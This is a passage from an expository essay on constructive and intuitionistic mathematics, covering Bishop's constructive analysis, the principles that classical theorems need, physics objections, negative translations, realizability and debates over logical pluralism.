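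Working within this core, Bishop rebuilt a large part of twentieth-century analysis in about two years, including the theory of integration, the Fourier transform, ergodic theorems (which concern the long-run averages of a changing system) and the basic theory of Hilbert spaces (the infinite-dimensional spaces used in quantum mechanics). He could seldom keep a classical theorem unchanged, and usually had to weaken its conclusion or add a hypothesis. A theorem from first-year calculus illustrates both changes.

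### The intermediate value theorem

According to the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function that is negative at one end of an interval and positive at the other is exactly zero somewhere in between. One classical proof repeatedly halves the interval, keeping the half on which the function changes sign. This requires checking the function's sign at each midpoint, which a constructivist cannot always do.

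To see why, let t be the number built from Goldbach's conjecture that may be positive, negative or zero. For x between 0 and 3, define

> f(x) = t + min(x − 1, 0) + max(x − 2, 0),

where "min" and "max" pick the smaller and the larger of two numbers. The graph climbs from t − 1 at x = 0 to height t at x = 1, stays flat at height t until x = 2, and then climbs to t + 1 at x = 3. Since t is tiny, f is negative at 0 and positive at 3. The position of the root, the point where f is zero, depends on t:

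- If t is positive, the only root is 1 − t, just to the left of 1.
- If t is negative, the only root is 2 − t, just to the right of 2.
- If t is zero, every point from 1 to 2 is a root.

Suppose a method produced an exact root r. We could then calculate r to within ¼. If the result is at most 1.5, then r is less than 2, so t cannot be negative. If the result is more than 1.5, then r is greater than 1, so t cannot be positive. In the first case, the earliest counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, if there is one, is not at an odd place in the list of even numbers, and in the second it is not at an even place. Nobody knows how to prove either statement.

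The root jumps from about 1 to about 2 when t moves from slightly above zero to slightly below it. No finite number of digits of t is therefore sure to be enough to locate the root, and a cleverer method would not help.

The approximate version of the theorem does have a constructive proof. Let f be continuous on the interval from 0 to 1, with f(0) = −1 and f(1) = 1. Then for every ε greater than 0, however small, one can find an x at which f(x) lies between −ε and ε:

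1. Use the rule that comes with f to choose n so large that f changes by less than ε/2 between neighbouring points of the list 0, 1/n, 2/n, …, 1.
2. At each point of the list, compute a fraction that differs from the value of f by less than ε/2. At the two ends use −1 and 1, which are exact.
3. Go through the fractions from left to right and stop at the first that is not negative. There must be one, because the last fraction is 1, and it cannot be at the left end, where the fraction is −1. Let x be the point where it occurs.
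4. The fraction at x is at least 0, so f(x) is greater than −ε/2. The fraction at the point just before x is negative, so f is less than ε/2 there, and therefore less than ε at x.

The proof works because we can always tell whether a fraction is negative, which we can't always do for a real number. For the function with the flat stretch, f(1.5) = t, so x = 1.5 is as accurate a solution as anyone is likely to want. The constructive mathematician Mark Mandelkern, in *Constructive Mathematics*, considers this version more important than any that gives an exact root. It applies to more functions, and people who use mathematics rarely need a solution closer than some chosen ε.

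With an extra hypothesis, one can again find an exact root. Call a function "locally nonzero" if, within any distance of any point, one can find a point where the function is definitely positive or definitely negative. The halving method then works if one replaces the midpoint with a point in the middle third of the interval where the function is nonzero. The function's sign there is known, so one can keep the part of the interval on which the sign changes. Each new interval is at most two-thirds as long as the last, and the intervals close in on an exact root. Polynomials that change sign satisfy the hypothesis, as do most functions that people write down. Nobody can show that the function with the flat stretch satisfies it, because near 1.5 its only value is t.

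Constructivists recover less of the extreme value theorem, which states that a continuous function on a closed interval reaches a greatest value at some point. A graph might have two peaks, one of height 1 and the other of height 1 + t. A constructivist can compute the greatest height to any accuracy and find points where the function comes arbitrarily close to it. But nobody can find a point where the function reaches it, since that would require knowing which peak is at least as high as the other.

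### Which principle does a theorem need?

Bishop suggested in 1975 that constructivists could study a classical theorem T by proving that LPO implies T, or some constructive substitute for it. But he called such implications "ugly" and wanted hypotheses more closely related to the particular problem. Constructive reverse mathematics grew out of this idea. Researchers look for a principle P that is provably equivalent to T in Bishop's mathematics. P is then exactly what one has to add to the common core to get T.

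The claim that every real number is either zero or nonzero is equivalent to LPO. The argument about Goldbach's conjecture already showed that the claim implies LPO. For the converse, we compute better and better approximations to a real number, writing 0 as long as they allow the number to be zero and 1 once they rule it out. By LPO, the resulting sequence either contains a 1, in which case the number is nonzero, or contains only 0s, in which case the number is zero.

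An exact intermediate value theorem implies a weaker principle, the lesser limited principle of omniscience (LLPO). According to LLPO, if a sequence of 0s and 1s contains at most one 1, then either all the terms in even places are 0 or all the terms in odd places are 0.

Other theorems need much more, including the least-upper-bound principle, on which classical analysis relies throughout. By this principle, any set of real numbers that has at least one member and is bounded above has a least upper bound, the smallest number that no member exceeds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a short proof that this implies the full law of excluded middle. Take any statement P, and let S be the set that contains 0 and also contains 1 if P is true. Suppose S has a least upper bound, and compute it closely enough to tell either that it is greater than 0 or that it is less than 1. This decides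 P. If the bound is greater than 0, then S has a member greater than 0, which can only be 1, so P is true. If the bound is less than 1, then 1 is not in S, so P is false.

| Classical claim | Principle that it implies |
|---|---|
| Every nonempty set of real numbers with an upper bound has a least upper bound | Excluded middle |
| Every real number is either zero or nonzero | LPO |
| A continuous function that changes sign has an exact root | LLPO |
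| If a real number cannot be zero, one can find a fraction between 0 and its size | Markov's principle |

All four claims are true in classical mathematics, so classical logic cannot show that one depends on a stronger principle than another. *Indeterministic finite-precision physics and intuitionistic mathematics* (2021) describes constructive mathematics as more versatile than classical mathematics because it distinguishes between classically equivalent statements.

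### Bishop's claim against Hilbert

Hilbert seemed to believe that many interesting theorems make constructive sense but have proofs that nobody could make constructive. Bishop answered in 1967 that "we do not know of even one such theorem".

Whether he was right depends on what counts as a constructive statement. The exact intermediate value theorem has a clear constructive meaning, that there is a method for finding roots, but its classical proof cannot be made constructive. Bishop would have excluded it, presumably because its hypotheses don't provide enough information to find a root. But if every theorem that cannot be proved constructively is counted as badly stated, nothing could count against his claim.

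A fairer test of Bishop's claim uses statements of the form "for every whole number n there is a whole number m such that …", where a calculation can check whether any given m works for a given n. Such statements have numerical meaning by any standard. In arithmetic, Bishop's claim holds for all of them, because logicians have proved that every statement of this form with a proof in classical arithmetic also has one in constructive arithmetic. Outside arithmetic, Bishop was reporting his experience, and the report was a good one for its time. He had gone through far more of analysis than any constructivist before him, and the theorems he met usually had a useful constructive version. Critics looked to physics for a theorem that had no such version.

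### Does physics need excluded middle?

Hellman (1998), in *Mathematical Constructivism in Spacetime*, accepts that Bishop's framework can accommodate most ordinary scientific uses of mathematics. In the 1990s he proposed several exceptions, starting with quantum mechanics.

Quantum theory represents the state of a system by a vector in a Hilbert space and each measurable quantity by an operator, which turns vectors into other vectors. The spectral theorem connects each operator with the possible results of a measurement and their probabilities. *Computability in Basic Quantum Mechanics* (2016) proves the theorem for bounded operators, which never stretch a vector by more than some fixed factor, in models of mathematics built from computable operations. But the operators for position, momentum and energy are usually unbounded, and *Effective Quantum Observables* repeats Hellman's observation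 that even the most elementary textbook problems need them.

Hellman's argument in *Constructive mathematics and quantum mechanics* (1993) relied on a theorem of Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards, by which such operators can turn a computable vector into an uncomputable one. A simple case is the harmonic oscillator, the quantum counterpart of a weight on a spring. In suitable units its energy levels are n + ½ for n = 0, 1, 2, …, and its energy operator H multiplies the nth component of a vector by n + ½. Let a(0), a(1), … be a list, without repetitions, of the code numbers of all computer programs that eventually stop, which one can generate by running all programs in parallel. Let v be the vector whose nth component is 1/2^a(n) divided by n + ½. Anyone can compute v to any accuracy, because its components shrink at a known rate. H turns v into a vector with components 1/2^a(n), whose squared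 length is the sum of the numbers 1/4^a(n). Anyone who could compute this sum to any accuracy could work out which programs stop, which no algorithm can do. The new vector exists classically because the sum is finite, but nobody can show constructively that it exists.

Douglas Bridges, who co-wrote the revised edition of Bishop's book, replied in 1995 that a constructivist would define the relevant operators differently. For instance, one could apply H only to vectors that come with a known rate at which the components of the result shrink, which excludes v. Hellman answered in *Quantum mechanical unbounded operators and constructive mathematics* that Bridges might be right about the definition, but that a constructivist still could not recognise the operators physicists use, and that any substitute would describe quantum phenomena less completely. A reviewer of the 1993 paper concluded that,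 since physicists do compute these probabilities, constructivists probably need better definitions, some of which the reviewer had already helped to propose. This seems right for predictions, since no experiment depends on a vector like v, but the constructivist still gives up the general theory in its simple classical form.

Hellman also argued in 1993 that Gleason's theorem has no constructive proof. The theorem shows that, in three or more dimensions, any consistent assignment of probabilities to measurement results must come from a quantum state. *Indeterministic finite-precision physics and intuitionistic mathematics* confirms that the theorem, as Hellman stated it, implies LLPO. But the philosopher Helen Billinge proved constructive alternatives, and in 1999 Bridges and Fred Richman, another leading constructivist, published what they called a constructive proof of the theorem itself.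 Brown (2000), in *Nominalist, predicativist, constructive physics*, recounts that Bridges wrote to him that Hellman was wrong, and that Hellman stood by his claim. They could both be right, because they were defending different formulations of the theorem. The formulations are classically equivalent, but as with the intermediate value theorem, only one of them needs a non-constructive principle. Gleason's theorem therefore supports Bishop's claim more than Hellman's.

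The best remaining candidate comes from general relativity. In the 1960s and in 1970 Stephen Hawking and Roger Penrose proved that, under very general conditions, spacetime must contain the path of a freely falling particle or a light ray that ends after a finite length and cannot be extended. Physicists take this as strong evidence that general relativity breaks down at the beginning of the universe and inside collapsing stars. The proof uses a general form of the extreme value theorem, which constructivists recover only in a much weaker form, to show that there is a longest path between two events, or between an event and a surface. It then derives a contradiction from the assumption that every path can be extended, so it gives no way of finding one that can't.

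Hellman claimed only that the theorems "appear to elude constructivization", and he noted that a constructive proof exists for a special class of highly symmetric universes. The mathematician Brian Davies later credited him with showing that the Hawking–Penrose theorem is not constructively valid, but Hellman never claimed to have proved that, as Katz and Katz (2011) point out in *Meaning in Classical Mathematics*. Katz and Katz, who are critics of Bishop, agree with Hellman that a constructive version is unlikely. They also reject Billinge's reply, which faults the theorem for not describing the singularity. They argue that the theorem concerns paths that cannot be extended, and that physicists can establish that such paths exist without describing a singular place. It remains an open question whether a useful constructive version exists.

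A constructivist could also deny that physics needs one. Mandelkern expects that once a physical theory is tested experimentally, only its constructive content will be useful. This is plausible for calculations, which always end in approximate numbers. It is less convincing for the singularity theorems, because physicists learned something important about a whole class of models from them without calculating anything. Hellman holds constructivists to the higher standard because nobody can say in advance what kind of universe we live in, and he thinks physicists should therefore be free to consider any coherent possibility.

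But even if he is right, the missing theorems are a problem mainly for constructivists who want constructive mathematics to replace the classical kind. Hellman distinguishes radical constructivists, who reject classical mathematics as incoherent or deficient in meaning, from liberal ones, who allow the two to coexist. Liberals can use classical analysis for spacetime and constructive analysis wherever they want a method. Richman's position is close to this. Asked how a constructive real line could model space or time, he answered that constructivists don't have a different real line. In his view, they study the same objects as everyone else and just don't use excluded middle in proofs. Hellman later defended "peaceful coexistence" between mathematical systems in *Mathematics and Its Logics* (2021).

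### Bishop's campaign

In 1967 Bishop called his book "constructivist propaganda" and said its ultimate goal was "to hasten the inevitable day when constructive mathematics will be the accepted norm". He thought Brouwer had failed partly because Brouwer explained his ideas badly and was inflexible, and he meant to do better. Soon after the book appeared, he toured American universities to lecture on it. Large audiences came, but few mathematicians changed how they worked. According to Crosilla, Bishop told the logician Anil Nerode that the trip might have done more harm than good because the audiences had not taken his work seriously. He also believed that the strain had contributed to his heart attack.

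Bishop removed the obscurity and strange theorems of intuitionism and showed that a constructivist could keep most of analysis, but most mathematicians still did not convert. So the prospect of losing much of analysis can't fully explain why they had rejected intuitionism earlier. Someone who already trusts the classical proof of a theorem has little reason to work harder for a constructive one unless they want the algorithm, and in 1967 few analysts did.

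Bishop took a softer line in a 1974 talk at a workshop in Boston, published the following year. He imagined Brouwer and Hilbert discussing their differences amicably, and suggested that perhaps Brouwer should not have called Hilbert's mathematics meaningless. He now presented constructive mathematics as a way of deepening classical mathematics, because it lets mathematicians mark which results come with a computation. In the same talk, he proposed restating classical theorems as consequences of LPO, which gives classical work a place in his program.

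However, Bishop opens the same paper by declaring a crisis in mathematics that only the wilfully blind could miss. He also accuses non-standard analysis, a classical theory that makes rigorous sense of infinitely small numbers, of a "debasement of meaning". Katz and Katz found that this accusation appears only in the published version and that he did not make it in his Boston talk. Heyting, by contrast, had praised the same theory in 1973 as a model of important mathematical research. Katz and Katz read Bishop's 1975 paper as treating constructive mathematics as a companion to classical mathematics, but they find that he again treated it as a replacement in his 1977 review of a calculus textbook based on infinitely small numbers.

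## Can each side state and check the other's theorems?

Classical mathematicians can accept every theorem in Bishop's book as it stands. Constructivists cannot accept every theorem in a classical textbook, but in arithmetic a mechanical rule translates each classical theorem into one they can prove. They can prove the theorems that matter most in computing without translating them. Classical mathematicians can also restate constructive claims in their own terms. Difficulties arise beyond arithmetic, and when someone tries to put both logics into one language.

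### The negative translation

In 1933 Gödel and Gerhard Gentzen, a young logician in Göttingen, independently found such a rule. According to *Unifying Conservation as Translation for General Calculi* (2026), neither seems to have known that Kolmogorov had published a similar one in 1925. Kolmogorov put "not not" in front of every part of a statement. In Gentzen's version, now the usual one, only "or" and "there exists" change. (Gödel also rewrote "if", as *On Various Negative Translations* (2011) points out.) If P* stands for the translation of P, the clauses for arithmetic are:

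| Statement | Translation |
|---|---|
| An equation between numbers | The same equation |
| P and Q | P* and Q* |
| If P then Q | If P* then Q* |
| Not P | Not P* |
| Every x has property A | Every x has property A* |
| P or Q | Not (not P* and not Q*) |
| There exists an x with property A | Not every x lacks property A* |

The last two rows write out the wider sense that "or" and "there exists" have in classical logic.

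Excluded middle, "P or not P", becomes "not (not P* and not not P*)". This means only that "not P*" and its negation do not both hold. Constructivists accept this for any statement, because a statement and its negation are contradictory together.

For an existence statement, take the property B from the earlier example about least numbers. Every number above 0 has B, and 0 has it exactly if Goldbach's conjecture has a counterexample. Classical arithmetic proves that there is a least number with B. The translation is that not every number fails to be the least number with B, and it has a constructive proof:

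1. Suppose that every number fails to be the least number with B.
2. Then 0 lacks B, because if 0 had B it would be the least.
3. But 1 has B, and since 0 lacks it, 1 is the least number with B. This contradicts step 1.

The definition of B also contains a "there exists" that needs translating, but the argument stays the same. The proof is correct, but readers don't learn from it whether the least number is 0 or 1.

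The rule works for all of arithmetic because double negation elimination, which constructivists reject in general, holds for every translated statement. It holds for equations because a calculation settles them. In *Classical arithmetic is part of intuitionistic arithmetic*, Potter gives the argument for statements about every number. Suppose "not not every x has A*", and take any number t. If t lacked A*, then not every x would have A*, which contradicts the supposition. So "not not A*" holds of t, and if double negation elimination already holds for A*, t has A*. Since t was any number, every x has A*.

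One can therefore translate a classical proof line by line and fill in a few constructive steps. Suppose the classical proof derives C from "P or Q" by showing that C follows from P and from Q. In the translation, C* follows from P* and from Q*. If C* were absurd, P* and Q* would both be absurd, which the translated "or" rules out. So "not not C*" holds, and hence C* does too.

Logic without "every" and "there exists" has a simpler rule. Valery Glivenko showed in 1929 that if P has a classical proof there, "not not P" has a constructive one, as with "not not (P or not P)". But Pereira, Barroso-Nascimento and Pimentel (2026) note in *Glivenko's theorems from an ecumenical perspective* that this fails in general once statements contain "every". A constructivist who knows that "not not A(x)" holds for each x cannot conclude "not not every x has A". Logicians call this inference the double negation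 shift.

The translation leaves the equation 0 = 1 unchanged, so translating a derivation of it in classical arithmetic would give a constructive proof of 0 = 1. Classical arithmetic is therefore consistent if constructive arithmetic is, and using excluded middle in arithmetic adds no risk of contradiction. Potter writes that, whatever the merits of intuitionism, "it does not buy us security from contradiction". Hilbert had wanted a proof that used only elementary reasoning about finite arrangements of symbols. This proof goes beyond that, because constructive arithmetic applies "not" and "if" to statements about all numbers, but a constructivist can still check every step.

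Gödel concluded that intuitionistic arithmetic seems narrower than classical arithmetic but contains it, "albeit with a somewhat deviant interpretation". Heyting replied that "for the intuitionist this interpretation is the essential thing". Brouwer had never based his case on the danger of contradiction, so Gödel's result did not weaken it, though it did remove one reason a cautious mathematician might have had for joining him.

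### Theorems that need no translation

The statements that gave Bishop's claim against Hilbert its fairer test don't need the translation. They have the form "for every x there is a y with R(x, y)", where a calculation can check R. Constructive arithmetic proves every statement of this form that classical arithmetic proves. The American logician Harvey Friedman published a short proof of this in 1978. Let A be the statement "there is a y with R(x, y)", with x left unspecified and R written as an equation. Suppose classical arithmetic proves A.

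1. By the negative translation, constructive arithmetic proves "not every y fails R(x, y)", which is constructively equivalent to "not not A".
2. In arithmetic, "not P" amounts to "if P then 0 = 1". So the last line of the constructive proof is "if (if A then 0 = 1), then 0 = 1".
3. Go through this proof and replace every equation E with "E or A". The result is still a correct constructive proof. The altered axioms are provable, and induction is still induction. The original proof may also use the rule that anything follows from 0 = 1. Its altered version holds because A implies every altered equation, and therefore every altered statement.
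4. Look at what has become of the last line. "0 = 1 or A" amounts to A. The altered form of A is "there is a y such that R(x, y) or A", which also amounts to A. So the last line is now "if (if A then A), then A".
5. "If A then A" is trivially true, so A follows. Since x could be any number, the whole statement follows.

Step 3 works because the only special fact constructive logic uses about absurdity is that everything follows from it, so the statement one wants to prove can replace absurdity.

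To apply this to computing, let x be a program's input and y a complete record of a run that finishes. "The program stops on every input" then has the required form, because one can check a record line by line. Classical and constructive arithmetic therefore prove the same programs to stop on every input. They also prove the same programs correct, provided a calculation can check whether an output is right for its input. Verifying such a program with excluded middle gives as strong a guarantee as verifying it constructively.

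Friedman's result also makes the dispute over Markov's principle somewhat less serious. In arithmetic, whenever constructivists can derive a contradiction from the assumption that a search goes on for ever, they can also prove that it ends.

Potter thinks that statements of this form include every number-theoretic statement anyone might conceivably use in reasoning about the world. Goldbach's conjecture and Fermat's last theorem are simpler, because each is only the claim that every number passes a certain check. If someone ever proves Goldbach's conjecture in classical arithmetic, a constructivist will be able to convert the proof into a constructive one without any new ideas about primes.

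But Friedman's method works only when a calculation can check whether the relation R holds between x and y. Classical arithmetic proves that for every program x there is a number y that is 0 if x eventually stops and 1 if it never does. No calculation can check in general that a program never stops, so the method does not apply to this statement. Constructive arithmetic cannot prove it, because a proof would provide an algorithm for deciding which programs stop, and no such algorithm exists.

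### Reading constructive theorems classically

Classical mathematicians, in turn, can usually accept a constructive theorem as written, though they then miss what is constructive about it. Westerståhl, in *Proofs instead of Meaning Explanations*, also warns that the constructive explanation of the logical words does not guarantee that the theorem will be classically true. The problem, which he credits to the British philosopher Michael Dummett, lies in the word "if". To prove "if P then Q", a constructivist need only turn proofs of P into proofs of Q. If P were classically provable but had no constructive proof, and Q were false, the constructive "if P then Q" might hold while the classical one failed. Nobody has found such a case, and none can arise in a theory that becomes its classical counterpart when one adds the law of excluded middle, as Bishop's mathematics does.

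To express the constructive content as well, Gödel proposed in 1933 to add the phrase "it is provable that" to ordinary classical logic. The phrase obeys a few rules:

- Whatever is provable is true.
- If P and "if P then Q" are both provable, so is Q.
- If P is provable, it is provable that P is provable.
- Every theorem is provable.

The translation puts "it is provable that" in front of each part of a constructive statement. "P or not P" becomes "either P is provable, or it is provable that P is not provable". A classical mathematician who accepts excluded middle has no reason to accept this translation, and can see why a constructivist declines to assert "P or not P". J. C. C. McKinsey and Alfred Tarski proved in 1948 that a statement is provable in intuitionistic logic without "every" and "there exists" if and only if its translation is provable in Gödel's system.

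"Provable" here has to mean provable by any correct means, not provable in some fixed formal system. By the first rule, a fixed system could show that it never proves 0 = 1, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. Provability by any correct means is nearly as hard to define precisely as Brouwer's mental constructions.

Stephen Kleene, an American logician, found a more concrete reading in 1945. He replaced proofs with numbers that encode data and computer programs, and defined when a number "realizes" a statement of arithmetic:

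- Any number realizes a true equation, and none realizes a false one.
- A realizer of "P and Q" encodes a realizer of P and one of Q.
- A realizer of "P or Q" encodes a label, which picks P or Q, and a realizer of the one picked.
- A realizer of "if P then Q" is a program that turns any realizer of P into a realizer of Q.
- A realizer of "there exists an x with A" encodes a particular number and a realizer showing that it has A.
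- A realizer of "every x has A" is a program that, given any number, produces a realizer showing that it has A.

*Understanding Intuitionism* describes a realizer as the information an intuitionist needs to complete what a true statement communicates. For instance, a realizer of "every number is even or odd" is a program that takes a number and outputs which it is. Kleene's student David Nelson showed that every theorem of constructive arithmetic has a realizer. Classical mathematicians can therefore read such a theorem as a claim about programs and check it by their own standards.

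However, some statements that constructive arithmetic cannot prove also have realizers. No program realizes "every program either stops or does not stop", because it would have to decide which programs stop. Since that statement has no realizer, any number realizes its negation, by the clause for "if". Bishop's mathematics leaves the statement open, whereas the Russian school refutes it, so realizability fits the Russian school's mathematics better. A classical mathematician who took realizability as the meaning of all constructive mathematics would credit Bishop with claims he never made.

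### What gets lost

A constructivist who translates a classical existence theorem gets a true statement but no example. In *Copies of classical logic in intuitionistic logic*, Gaspar (2012) says that "not every x lacks property A" expresses the usual "there exists", while the constructive "there exists" adds that we know such an x. Friedman's method recovers the example only when the property is checkable.

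This loss becomes more serious in analysis, which relies on the axiom of countable choice. If for every whole number n there is an x with A(n, x), the axiom provides a function f such that A(n, f(n)) holds for every n. Bishop accepted the axiom because a constructive proof of the premise already contains a method for finding x. But the translated premise means only that, for each n, it is absurd for every x to fail to satisfy A(n, x), which doesn't provide an x for f to pick. The obvious way round this is the double negation shift, which constructivists can't use.

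No cleverer argument will prove the translated axiom either. By excluded middle, every number n either has a given property B or doesn't, so countable choice gives a function whose value is 0 if n has B and 1 if it doesn't. With enough functions of this kind, one can prove that arithmetic is consistent. But Nicolas Goodman showed in the 1970s that without excluded middle, adding choice to constructive arithmetic, extended to deal with functions, yields no new theorems about numbers. So if that system proved the translated axiom, arithmetic could prove its own consistency, contrary to Gödel's second theorem.

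The assurance that excluded middle is harmless in arithmetic does not automatically extend to classical analysis. In 1962 Clifford Spector reduced the consistency of classical analysis to that of a system without excluded middle, but he had to add a new principle modelled on Brouwer's theory of choice sequences. Logicians have disagreed about whether this principle is constructive.

### Two negations in one language

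If everyone used both sets of logical words side by side instead of translating, the classical and intuitionist negations would become equivalent, as Popper showed in 1947 in *On the Theory of Deduction, Part II*. He described the intuitionist negation of a statement as the weakest statement that contradicts it. The classical negation also fits this description, and any two statements that fit it must imply each other.

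A version of the argument needs only two rules that both sides accept for their own "not". The first is that a statement and its negation together give a contradiction. The second is that if P, together with other assumptions, leads to a contradiction, then those other assumptions imply the negation of P. This version assumes that both rules apply to every sentence of the combined language.

1. Assume the classical negation of P. Adding P gives a contradiction, so by the second rule for the intuitionist "not", the intuitionist negation of P follows.
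2. The same argument with the two negations exchanged shows that the intuitionist negation of P implies the classical one.
3. The two are therefore equivalent. The classical "not" obeys double negation elimination, so the intuitionist "not" obeys it too, and excluded middle follows.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson took results of this kind to show that the two sides cannot both be right, because either classical logic is incoherent or, as he thinks, intuitionists overlook some valid inferences. Schechter (2011) replied in *Juxtaposition* that the collapse depends on applying rules like the second one without restriction. He constructed a combined logic that keeps every theorem and valid inference of each side, stated in its own vocabulary, and in which the two kinds of words remain distinct. An intuitionist has a reason to restrict the second rule, since it turns a derivation into a construction,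 and an assumption that is only classically meaningful provides nothing to construct with. The collapse is therefore a stronger objection to combining the logics without restrictions than to their coexistence.

The Swedish logician Dag Prawitz proposed a different solution in 2015. In his system, both sides share "and", "not" and "every", but each has its own "or", "if" and "there exists". The intuitionist versions keep their strict rules. The classical versions have rules that build the negative translation into the symbols:

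- Infer the classical "P or Q" if "not P" and "not Q" together lead to a contradiction.
- Infer the classical "if P then Q" if P and "not Q" together lead to a contradiction.
- Infer the classical "there exists an x with A" if "every x lacks A" leads to a contradiction.

Both sides can prove "P or not P" for every P with the classical "or", but neither can with the intuitionist one. In a dialogue Pimentel (2025) uses to explain the idea, the intuitionist accepts a classical "or" once the classical logician spells it out as "not (not A and not B)".

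Classical and intuitionist logic share one "not" here, so there aren't two negations that could collapse into one. *Connecting Base-Extension Semantics, Beth Semantics, and Ecumenical Logic* (2026) explains that "if P then absurdity" is equivalent whether the "if" is classical or intuitionist. The difference is in where one can use double negation elimination, which is allowed when the conclusion is classical, but not in general when it contains an intuitionist "or", "if" or "there exists".

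However, the classical "if" gets weaker when the two vocabularies mix. From P and the classical "if P then Q" one can infer only "not not Q", unless Q is itself classical. If Q begins with an intuitionist "there exists", a classical argument for Q will not yield an example. Pereira and colleagues count it as an advantage that the system keeps track of such differences. They credit Peter Krauss, who described a similar system in an unpublished 1992 manuscript, with the insight that this shows where a proof needs classical reasoning. In *Classical and constructive logics together*, de Paiva (2025) hopes that shared systems will make it easier to exchange results between proof assistants, the programs that check formal proofs.

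### Can an intuitionist say "never"?

Prawitz's system lets both sides write down and check each other's theorems. Hellman's deeper complaint was that an intuitionist cannot state the belief that divides them. A classical mathematician believes that Goldbach's conjecture might be true even if nobody could ever prove it. For an intuitionist, to show that P can never have a proof is to prove "not P". So "P is true but can never be proved" becomes the contradiction "P and not P", and "P can be neither proved nor refuted" becomes another contradiction, "not P and not not P".

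*Never Say "Never"!* (Hellman 2021, first published in 1989) also turned this against the intuitionists' own case, in an argument that Fernàndez Diez (2003) sets out in *Is the language of intuitionistic mathematics adequate for intuitionistic purposes?* Intuitionists justify refusing excluded middle partly on the grounds that some problems may never be solved. Dummett, for example, wrote that the supply of unsolved problems "will never dry up". Interpreted intuitionistically, this means that there is a method for producing a new unsolved problem at every stage of knowledge, but Dummett was not claiming that. Hellman concluded that intuitionists need classical language to explain why they reject classical logic.

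Fernàndez Diez concedes that pure intuitionist language cannot express absolute unprovability, but denies that intuitionists need to express it. He says that doing so helps them argue with classical mathematicians in classical terms, but is not needed for their own mathematics. To justify rejecting excluded middle, they can point to particular problems that nobody has solved. Hellman had already dismissed this as a "paltry observation", and he has a point, since any particular problem may yet be solved. The theorem that no program decides which programs stop gives the intuitionist a better answer. Anyone who takes excluded middle to imply a decision method, and a method to be a program, can reject the general law without predicting what mathematicians will never know. However, Brouwer did not equate methods with programs.

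Intuitionists can also say in ordinary language that they have no proof of P. Heyting distinguished this factual "not" from the mathematical "not" in 1956. But "we have no proof" describes only the present, while the classical belief is about what is true regardless of what anyone proves.

The intuitionist could instead insist that the negative translation captures everything a classical mathematician can sensibly mean. Westerståhl doubts that the two would ever agree on this, because a classical mathematician told that a theorem "really" means its translation may deny having meant that. He sees a lasting asymmetry, in that classical mathematicians can restate intuitionist claims in a way that intuitionists recognise, but intuitionists have no restatement of classical claims that classical mathematicians need accept. Dummett had hoped that both sides could meet on neutral ground, in a theory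 of meaning whose own logic neither disputes. Westerståhl finds an asymmetry here too, since intuitionists can prove that a suitable version of Kripke's models exactly captures intuitionistic logic but have no corresponding proof for classical logic with "every" and "there exists".

It doesn't follow that the classical belief is empty, and Potter thinks that intuitionists in particular should hesitate to call it empty. A finitist, who allows only elementary reasoning about finite objects, cannot make sense of the intuitionist's "not" when it applies to statements about all numbers, because the intuitionist explains it by referring to all possible proofs. *The conveyability of intuitionism, an essay on mathematical cognition* makes a similar point about a sceptic who rejects the intuitionist's notion of the set of natural numbers. Potter presents Dummett with a dilemma. If a logical word has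 meaning only when speakers can fully display their grasp of it in use, the finitist's objection succeeds and much of intuitionist arithmetic must be rejected too. If the standard is loose enough to admit the intuitionist's words, it also admits classical arithmetic, which can be built from them by definition.

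## Is it a real disagreement or two subjects under one name?

Classical mathematicians and followers of Bishop disagree about very little. They accept different proofs, but no theorem in Bishop's mathematics contradicts a classical one, and Westerståhl observes that some mathematicians do both. But Brouwer and Dummett really did disagree with classical mathematicians. They thought the classical "or" and "there exists" had no legitimate meaning for infinite collections, so they could not regard classical mathematics as just another subject. Many philosophers now call themselves pluralists about the two kinds of mathematics, but they use the word for claims of very different strength.

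### Three things "pluralism" can mean

A pluralist may claim that:

- both kinds of mathematics deserve toleration, so neither side should keep the other out of journals and universities;
- both are worth pursuing, because each produces something valuable that the other doesn't;
- both are correct, which is pluralism about truth.

Mathematicians can tolerate a practice without thinking it correct, as Heyting did when he stopped asking others to give up excluded middle. A classical mathematician may think that excluded middle is obviously true and that constructivists are needlessly cautious, and still judge their papers fairly. Mathematicians can even value work done by a standard they reject. A classical mathematician who needs an algorithm has good reason to want a constructive proof, and a constructivist can learn from a classical proof which theorem to aim for.

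Physicists have similar disputes over how to interpret quantum mechanics. The mathematician Timothy Chow, quoted in Scientific American's *Is Mathematics Like Science Pluralistic*, points out that these disputes hardly interfere with physics, because physicists agree on what counts as a correct calculation and what it predicts. Mathematicians agree on slightly less, since they dispute whether a proof that uses excluded middle establishes its conclusion. But they agree on whether the proof follows the classical rules, so each side can check the other's work.

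Pluralism about truth is harder to defend, and even to state. DeVidi remarks in *Pluralisms, Mathematical and Logical* that people readily advocate pluralism about mathematics in the pub but seldom in print, because the claim that more than one mathematics is correct is hard to make sense of. Brouwer proved that every function defined on the whole real line is continuous, and classical mathematicians prove that some are not. If both are right, either they mean different things by the same words or truth is relative to something.

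### Do the two sides mean the same by "or" and "not"?

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued in 1970 that someone who tries to deny a law of logic only changes the subject. If a person refuses to accept "P or not P", he thought, the best explanation is that they mean something else by "or" or "not". Quine still considered classical logic better than its rivals for its simplicity and familiarity.

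Carnap had drawn a more permissive conclusion in 1934. He wrote that "in logic, there are no morals", meaning that everyone is free to build whatever form of language they like, as long as they state its rules clearly instead of offering philosophical arguments for it. He called this the principle of tolerance. If he was right, there is no fact about whether Brouwer's logic or Hilbert's is correct, and people can only ask which language is more useful for some purpose.

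People can use the same mathematical word for different subjects. Restall (2024), in *What can we mean?*, asks whether there is a number n with n = n + 1. In ordinary arithmetic there isn't. But we can also say that two collections have the same number if their members pair off exactly. The number of all the natural numbers then equals itself plus one, because adding an object to an infinite list leaves a list that still pairs off with the original. Nobody needs to argue about this, because everyday use of "number" never settled whether to include infinite numbers.

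In a passage Westerståhl quotes, Bridges similarly restates Brouwer's theorem about continuous functions as a theorem about "intuitionistically definable" functions on the "intuitionistic real line". The restated theorem no longer contradicts anything in a classical textbook. Westerståhl also sees signs that the two sides mean different things even where they agree. Both assert that a particular enormous number is either prime or not prime. The intuitionist asserts this because a calculation would settle the question, while the classical mathematician can cite the law of excluded middle.

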